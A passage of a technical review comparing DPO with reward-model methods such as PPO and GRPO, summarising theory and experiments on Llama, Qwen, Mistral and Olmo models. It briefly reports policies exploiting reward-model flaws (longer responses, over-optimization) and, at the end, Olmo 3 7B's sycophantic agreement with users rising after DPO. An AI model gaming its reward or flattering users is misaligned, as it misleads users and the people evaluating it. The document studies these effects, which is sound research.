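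Even this advantage requires finding the best k features, which is impractical with thousands to choose from. Penalizing the weights is practical, but the guaranteed error shrinks more slowly as n grows. The lower limit for the policy applies only when n is around d², or 17 million comparisons, and at that size the practical reward model has a weaker guarantee than DPO. The theorem therefore proves an advantage for a method developers could hardly use, although the practical method may do better than its guarantee.

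The experiments support this more directly. On GPT-2 Large, with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards by a wider margin as the data became scarcer. This held for judging both which response was better and which was safer.

An earlier analysis by Nika and colleagues (2024), *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, favoured DPO when data are plentiful. As Shi and colleagues describe it, that analysis also assumed linear rewards but did not assume that most features are irrelevant. When the reward model can represent the true reward, having only n comparisons to learn d features adds a shortfall on the order of √(d/n) for the two-stage method and d/(βn) for DPO. The second expression is smaller once n exceeds d/β². With 4,096 features, that is about 4,100 comparisons at β = 1 and 410,000 at β = 0.1.

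These expressions come from upper bounds, so they cannot prove that either method needs fewer comparisons. Nika and colleagues also measured expected reward without subtracting the KL penalty. Both methods maximize reward minus the penalty, so by this measure both have an additional error that more data cannot remove. When the reward model cannot represent the true reward, the two-stage method has a further error that depends on how closely the model can approximate it.

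### If judging is easier than producing

A reward model contains only information that was already in the comparisons, so Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why fitting one should help at all. They prove that, with perfect optimization, the two methods have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions, however few comparisons there are. With a reference policy, the policy class must also contain the solution.

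They then compared the methods under conditions as close to the theorem's as they could manage. They trained language models from the Pythia series to summarize Reddit posts. Both methods used the same human comparisons and starting model, and both trained the policy with DPO. In the version with a reward model, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries better than those from ordinary DPO. A round of this training also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same human comparisons.

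Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations:

- Extra generated data might make the policy easier to optimize. They nearly tripled the number of prompts used for generated summaries, and the win rate hardly changed.
- A reward model might make better use of varied data. They replaced the comparisons with pairs written by a single policy and labelled by GPT-4o, and the reward model could still improve the DPO policy.
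- DPO might fail to stay close to the reference policy, as the coverage theory suggests. Both versions used the same form of regularization, and the gap remained.

They accept that these factors may contribute, but doubt that any of them explains the whole gap.

Another explanation is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. One test of this compared an ordinary reward model, a model that scores a response by adding up a policy's log-probabilities for its tokens, and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out comparisons from the same dataset, the ordinary model was the most accurate and the implicit reward the least. The ranking was the same when the models had to pick the best of many new summaries, so the ordinary model's advantage was not limited to unfamiliar responses.

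Their own hypothesis is that judging a response is often simpler than producing one. For example, you can check a route through a maze by seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one you need to know which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks often learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, the first stage can find it from limited data, and the second stage then considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

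This is consistent with their equivalence theorem, which assumes that the learner finds the best fit among all functions without favouring simple ones. They also prove that, under certain conditions, DPO would match the two-stage method if it searched only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The only way they know to impose this restriction is to fit a reward and then optimize it.

The hypothesis implies a small reward model should be enough. In their experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement. This is good evidence that judging these summaries doesn't require a large model. The hypothesis also fits their other results, but they had those results before they proposed it, so that agreement is weaker evidence.

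### Connections to the older case for utilities

Wirth and colleagues give as one argument for fitting rewards that they are often simpler than long-term values, because they don't depend on the environment. The simplicity hypothesis supports this argument. For a language model, the reference policy plays a similar role to the environment, because it affects the value of an opening word but not the reward of a finished response.

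The evidence is weaker for their other main argument, that a utility function gets more out of each comparison because it generalizes to new behaviour. The reward models of Swamy and colleagues ranked new summaries better than DPO's implicit rewards did. But the coverage theorem's guarantee comes from limiting how far the policy can move, and does not assume that a reward model generalizes well to responses outside the data. When the reward model leaves out something people care about, as the coffee robot's utility function left out the meeting room, the results on limited reward models favour learning the policy directly.

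Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) take the argument for reward models as their motivation in *DDO-RM*, but describe the strongest theoretical separations as stylized. Their method uses a reward model to score several candidate responses, raises the probabilities of those that score above average, and trains the policy to match the new probabilities. On a 410-million-parameter model, it ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO. They did not compare it with PPO using the same reward model, so the improvement could come from the reward model, the new way of using it, or both.

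## Measured comparisons of reward models and direct optimization

In theory either method can perform better, so developers also have to look at experiments. Most experiments compare DPO with PPO. PPO uses a reward model and fresh responses from the current policy, while DPO in its original form uses neither. If PPO performs better, either difference could be the reason. The quality of the labels can also differ, because PPO learns from a reward model's scores and DPO learns from the original judgments.

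Developers can vary the source of the labels and the source of the responses separately:

| Training method | Source of labels | Source of responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | People or other models | Fixed, often from other models |
| Offline DPO with a reward model | Reward model | Fixed, from the starting policy |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Reward model | Current policy |
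| Online DPO with an answer checker | A program that checks answers | Current policy |
| PPO with a reward model | Reward model | Current policy |

In online DPO, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, a reward model or a checker picks a better and a worse one, and the DPO loss updates the policy on that pair. Iterative DPO works in larger batches, and the policy generates new responses only after training on the previous batch. A developer can therefore use DPO with a reward model.

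### Results from 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compares the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming. For dialogue, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on a public dataset of 170,000 comparisons between assistant responses. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's response 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. PPO's lead shrank to 36% against 28% when the researchers used iterative DPO, in which a reward model labels the policy's own responses.

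The safety experiment shows how much DPO depends on where the compared responses come from. The starting model gave safe responses 41.6% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5%, but DPO raised it only to 55.4%. The starting model had learned from a different dataset, so the responses in the comparisons were unlike its own. Training the starting model on safe responses from the comparison dataset before applying DPO raised DPO's result to 71.8%. Iterative DPO reached 99.9% by its third round, but its responses remained much less helpful than PPO's.

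In the programming experiments, neither method used a learned reward model, so one cannot explain PPO's advantage. The researchers ran each program on test cases and used the results as rewards for PPO and as labels for DPO. On a set of competition problems, the 34-billion-parameter starting model solved 15.2%. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%. After DPO on a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs, the model solved none.

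PPO also needed careful tuning to outperform iterative DPO on the introductory problems of another programming test. A basic version with small batches solved 18.0% of them, compared with 34.2% for iterative DPO. Larger batches and two other changes raised PPO's result to 44.4%.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used both methods to train the 13-billion-parameter model Tülu 2 on the same comparisons. Averaged over five datasets, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on a set of 11 benchmarks. It was 2.9 points ahead in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 behind in truthfulness. The PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain the gain in reasoning. PPO differed from DPO in using both a reward model and fresh responses generated during training, so the experiment does not show which of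 them helped.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training using the IPO loss for both. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judges, labelled a fixed set of comparisons. The offline policy learned directly from these. For the online policy, a smaller preference model learned from the same comparisons and then labelled the policy's new responses. The online policy reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the reference policy.

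Two further tests narrow down the reason. In one, Tang and colleagues saved all the labelled pairs from an online run and trained an offline policy on them in random order. In the original order, the offline policy would have gone through exactly the same updates as the online one. In random order, the pairs brought little improvement over the original comparisons on three of the four datasets, but closed much of the gap on the fourth, which contained chatbot conversations. Labels from a preference model were therefore not enough in most cases. The policy also had to see each pair at about the time it was writing such responses, although slight shuffling did no harm.

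In the other test, both responses in each pair came from a finished online policy, so their quality was high. The offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point. Pairs from a model close to the starting policy worked better. These experiments used policies with 770 million parameters, but the gap persisted when Tang and colleagues tried larger ones.

### Fresh responses with the same labeller

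In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how training on fresh responses affects Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained the model separately on chat and on mathematics. For chat, an existing reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. For mathematics, a program checked each answer against the known solution, and they paired a correct response with an incorrect one.

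For each task, all versions of DPO used the same starting model and the same source of labels. They differed in how often the latest policy replaced the model that generated the responses. The offline version never replaced it, so every response came from the starting model. The fully online version replaced it after every training step, and the intermediate versions did so every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

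The researchers also tried *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a variant of PPO. GRPO generates a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the first has a weight of +0.75 and each of the others has −0.25.

One column of the table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, after training on mathematics. The other two show scores on two chat benchmarks after training on chat, with GPT-4o as the judge.

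| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new responses every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Moving from offline to online DPO added 5.0 points on Math500, 23.4 on AlpacaEval and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. Both used the same source of labels, so better labels do not explain the gain. The difference between online DPO and GRPO was much smaller, and each scored higher on one of the chat benchmarks.

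Fresh responses can help without a learned reward model, as they did in mathematics, where no version had one. In chat, every version had one, including offline DPO. The experiment therefore doesn't measure what a reward model adds to a fixed set of human judgments. But people cannot label new chat responses at every training step, so a developer who wants fresh responses usually needs some kind of automatic judge.

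The responses did not have to come from the latest version of the model. In mathematics, replacing the model that generated responses every 100 steps gave an accuracy of 58.9%, about the same as replacing it every step. Replacing it less often can reduce costs because the developer can generate many responses in parallel while training continues. For chat, an interval of 100 steps made training unstable, but intervals of 5 and 10 steps worked.

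These results seem to conflict with the 2024 programming experiments, in which iterative DPO made the model worse even with reliable labels. One possible reason is that the 2024 researchers used a solution from the dataset whenever all five of the model's attempts failed, so some preferred programs were unlike anything the model would write. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems where every attempt failed. The tasks, models and settings also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

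Online training also gives the policy more opportunity to exploit flaws in the labeller. The chat reward model favoured long responses, and the policy's responses generally grew longer during training, so Lanchantin and colleagues adjusted for length when choosing which version of each model to keep. Training on chat alone also reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. A model trained on both tasks at once reached 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval, so the answer checker prevented the drop in maths accuracy without hurting chat performance.

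### Different algorithms with the same reward model

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed DDO-RM, argue that a fair comparison of methods that use a reward model needs the same reward model and prompts, and a matched budget of generated responses. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) come close to this in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with online DPO, PPO and GRPO, using one reward model and the same 7,500 prompts from real users.

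Bhaskar and colleagues mainly tested whether models should write out their reasoning before answering a chat prompt. Doing so improved the average score by 1.5 to 4 points and helped under all three algorithms. GRPO gave the best overall results. They found that the method depended on a strong reward model.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which reports average scores over eight kinds of task for several small models, also shows small differences between DPO and PPO. DPO scored 4.70 and PPO 4.94 on SmolLM 3B, while DPO scored 6.45 and PPO 6.23 on Llama 3.2 3B. This is weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because training with either one changed each model's score by at most 0.14, too little to show much about which is better.

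*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is a controlled comparison of many loss functions. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, in about 240 runs that shared code and data wherever possible. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO reached 58.0% accuracy, ordinary training to imitate correct solutions reached 54.4%, and DPO on pairs of the model's own responses reached 49.1%.

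At the same size, Li compared DPO with 19 variants, including IPO, and ran each five times. After a correction for the number of tests, no variant was significantly better than DPO. The best variant scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, which may be a real difference, but five runs were too few to confirm it. Only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. It has no reference policy and scores a response by its average log-probability per token.

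The ranking changed completely at 7 billion parameters. SimPO came first with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9% and imitation with 76.4%. Li did not run GRPO at this size, so we don't know whether it would have kept its advantage.

Answer format explains part of these results. Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 62.9% of the problems correctly but put its answer in the required format only 10.7% of the time. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained with SimPO formatted its answers unusually well. When Li tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a harder set of problems, they scored within 0.54 points of each other. The choice of algorithm therefore made a large difference on the training task but almost none on MATH.

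### The effect of better labels

In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, changing the data mattered more than changing the algorithm. They trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, and its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Much of this range comes from a drop in the model's safety score, which fell from 91.8 to 58.1 after training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots.

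The datasets contain different prompts and responses, so the range doesn't measure the effect of labels alone. Ivison and colleagues ran a cleaner test on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model had rated each response. They formed one set of preferences from the overall rating and another from the average of separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. The responses were the same, but the second set raised the average score from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain of 0.7 points, which equals PPO's average advantage over DPO.

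Better reward models did little to improve the average performance of policies trained with PPO. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%, but its average over all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on a wider mix of comparisons raised its score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell slightly, to 61.6. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it.

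### Ranking responses and writing them

A DPO policy's implicit rewards can rank responses, so researchers can compare them with an explicit reward model. Swamy and colleagues found that ordinary reward models ranked new summaries more accurately. Tang and colleagues made a similar comparison with their IPO policies, whose implicit rewards have the same form. The policies agreed with the 11-billion-parameter judge on at most about 70% of the training comparisons, while separate preference models of the same size agreed on 70% to 90%.

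The preference models also did better on the new responses that appeared during online training. Their accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the responses in the original comparisons, which may partly explain why online training eventually over-optimized. A preference model has an advantage in this test because it takes both responses as input together, while a policy scores each one separately. Tang and colleagues note that a reward model, which also scores one response at a time, would have made the comparison fairer.

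Worse ranking is probably not the reason offline policies write worse responses than online ones. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little correlation with response quality. The online policies wrote better responses, yet they ranked the original comparisons correctly less than half the time.

This is possible because, as in the example from Fisch and colleagues, a policy can rank a pair correctly while moving probability to other responses, which may be worse than both. Tang and colleagues observed one sign of this when all their policies became less likely to produce the preferred responses during training, with the clearest drop in the offline ones.

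Online training would expose a bad response as soon as the policy started generating it. The policy doesn't need to rank old responses well, because the preference model does the ranking and the comparisons change as the policy improves.

### What developers of open models do

Technical reports that detail the training of some recent open models show that developers often combine DPO with other methods. We can't infer from these reports what the developers of closed models do.

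*Jais 2* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement. The developers of this family of Arabic-centred models applied DPO to more than 200,000 pairs, and cite its not needing an external reward model as an advantage. They report that DPO improved instruction following in both English and Arabic. They also name Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier open models with a DPO stage.

Mistral uses online DPO, in which the current policy writes two responses to each prompt and a judge predicts which is better (*Ministral 3*, 2026). The developers call this judge a pairwise reward model, but it takes two responses at once, so it is a preference model in the 2017 survey's sense. The method first learns a preference model, then fits the policy to that model's predictions with a loss designed for direct policy learning.

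The judge gives a probability instead of naming a winner. If it prefers a₁ with probability 0.8, the loss is

0.8 × (DPO loss if a₁ wins) + 0.2 × (DPO loss if a₂ wins).

The loss is lowest when the implicit reward of a₁ is ln 4, or about 1.39, above that of a₂. If only a single winner were recorded, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew, the weakness Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified. The developers also adjust the judge so that its probabilities are better calibrated.

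They report that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than offline DPO. One reason they give is that online DPO helps remove the model's own faults, such as responses that never end. A response that gets stuck in a loop automatically loses the comparison. A fixed set of finished responses from other models would contain few examples of this fault, so offline DPO would have little chance to correct it.

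Online DPO is the last training stage for the reasoning versions of Ministral 3. The developers first train the model on worked examples, then use GRPO on mathematics, programming and visual problems. A second round of GRPO covers general prompts, where a language model checks each response against a list of criteria and the reward is the share of criteria met. Online DPO then improves the model's conversational style. The judge in this stage is given only the final answer, without the reasoning that led to it.

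The Allen Institute for AI uses DPO before reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a version of DPO in which nobody judges the pairs. For its reasoning model, the preferred response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model is better. Neither response comes from the policy being trained.

In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO on these pairs still raised the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 72.9, while training the model to imitate the preferred responses lowered it to 64.5. The developers suspect that the preferred responses were worse than the examples the model had already learned from, but that the contrast with much weaker responses was still informative. DPO can therefore help without fresh responses, although they helped a great deal in the experiments of Lanchantin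 and colleagues.

The developers also tested whether DPO was worth keeping before a reinforcement learning stage that rewards the model mainly for results a program can check, such as correct answers and working code.

| Training after the initial examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1 |
| DPO | 72.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Each score comes from a single run, so small differences are uncertain. On tasks that reinforcement learning targeted directly, models with and without DPO often ended up with similar scores. DPO's advantage lasted on tasks that reinforcement learning did not improve, such as general chat.

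The 32-billion-parameter chat model shows a similar division. DPO raised its AlpacaEval score from 42.2 to 69.7, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 59.8. On the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, DPO raised the score from 8.2 to 23.3, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 57.9. A developer who cares about both chat and mathematics therefore has a reason to use both stages and to check that reinforcement learning does not undo DPO's gains in chat.

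Benchmarks like these can miss side effects of the labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate at which Olmo 3 7B agreed with users when it should not have more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The DPO data included 125,000 pairs labelled by the larger-model rule and 125,000 labelled by a GPT model. When the researchers trained separate models on each kind, the GPT-labelled pairs led to less of this behaviour.
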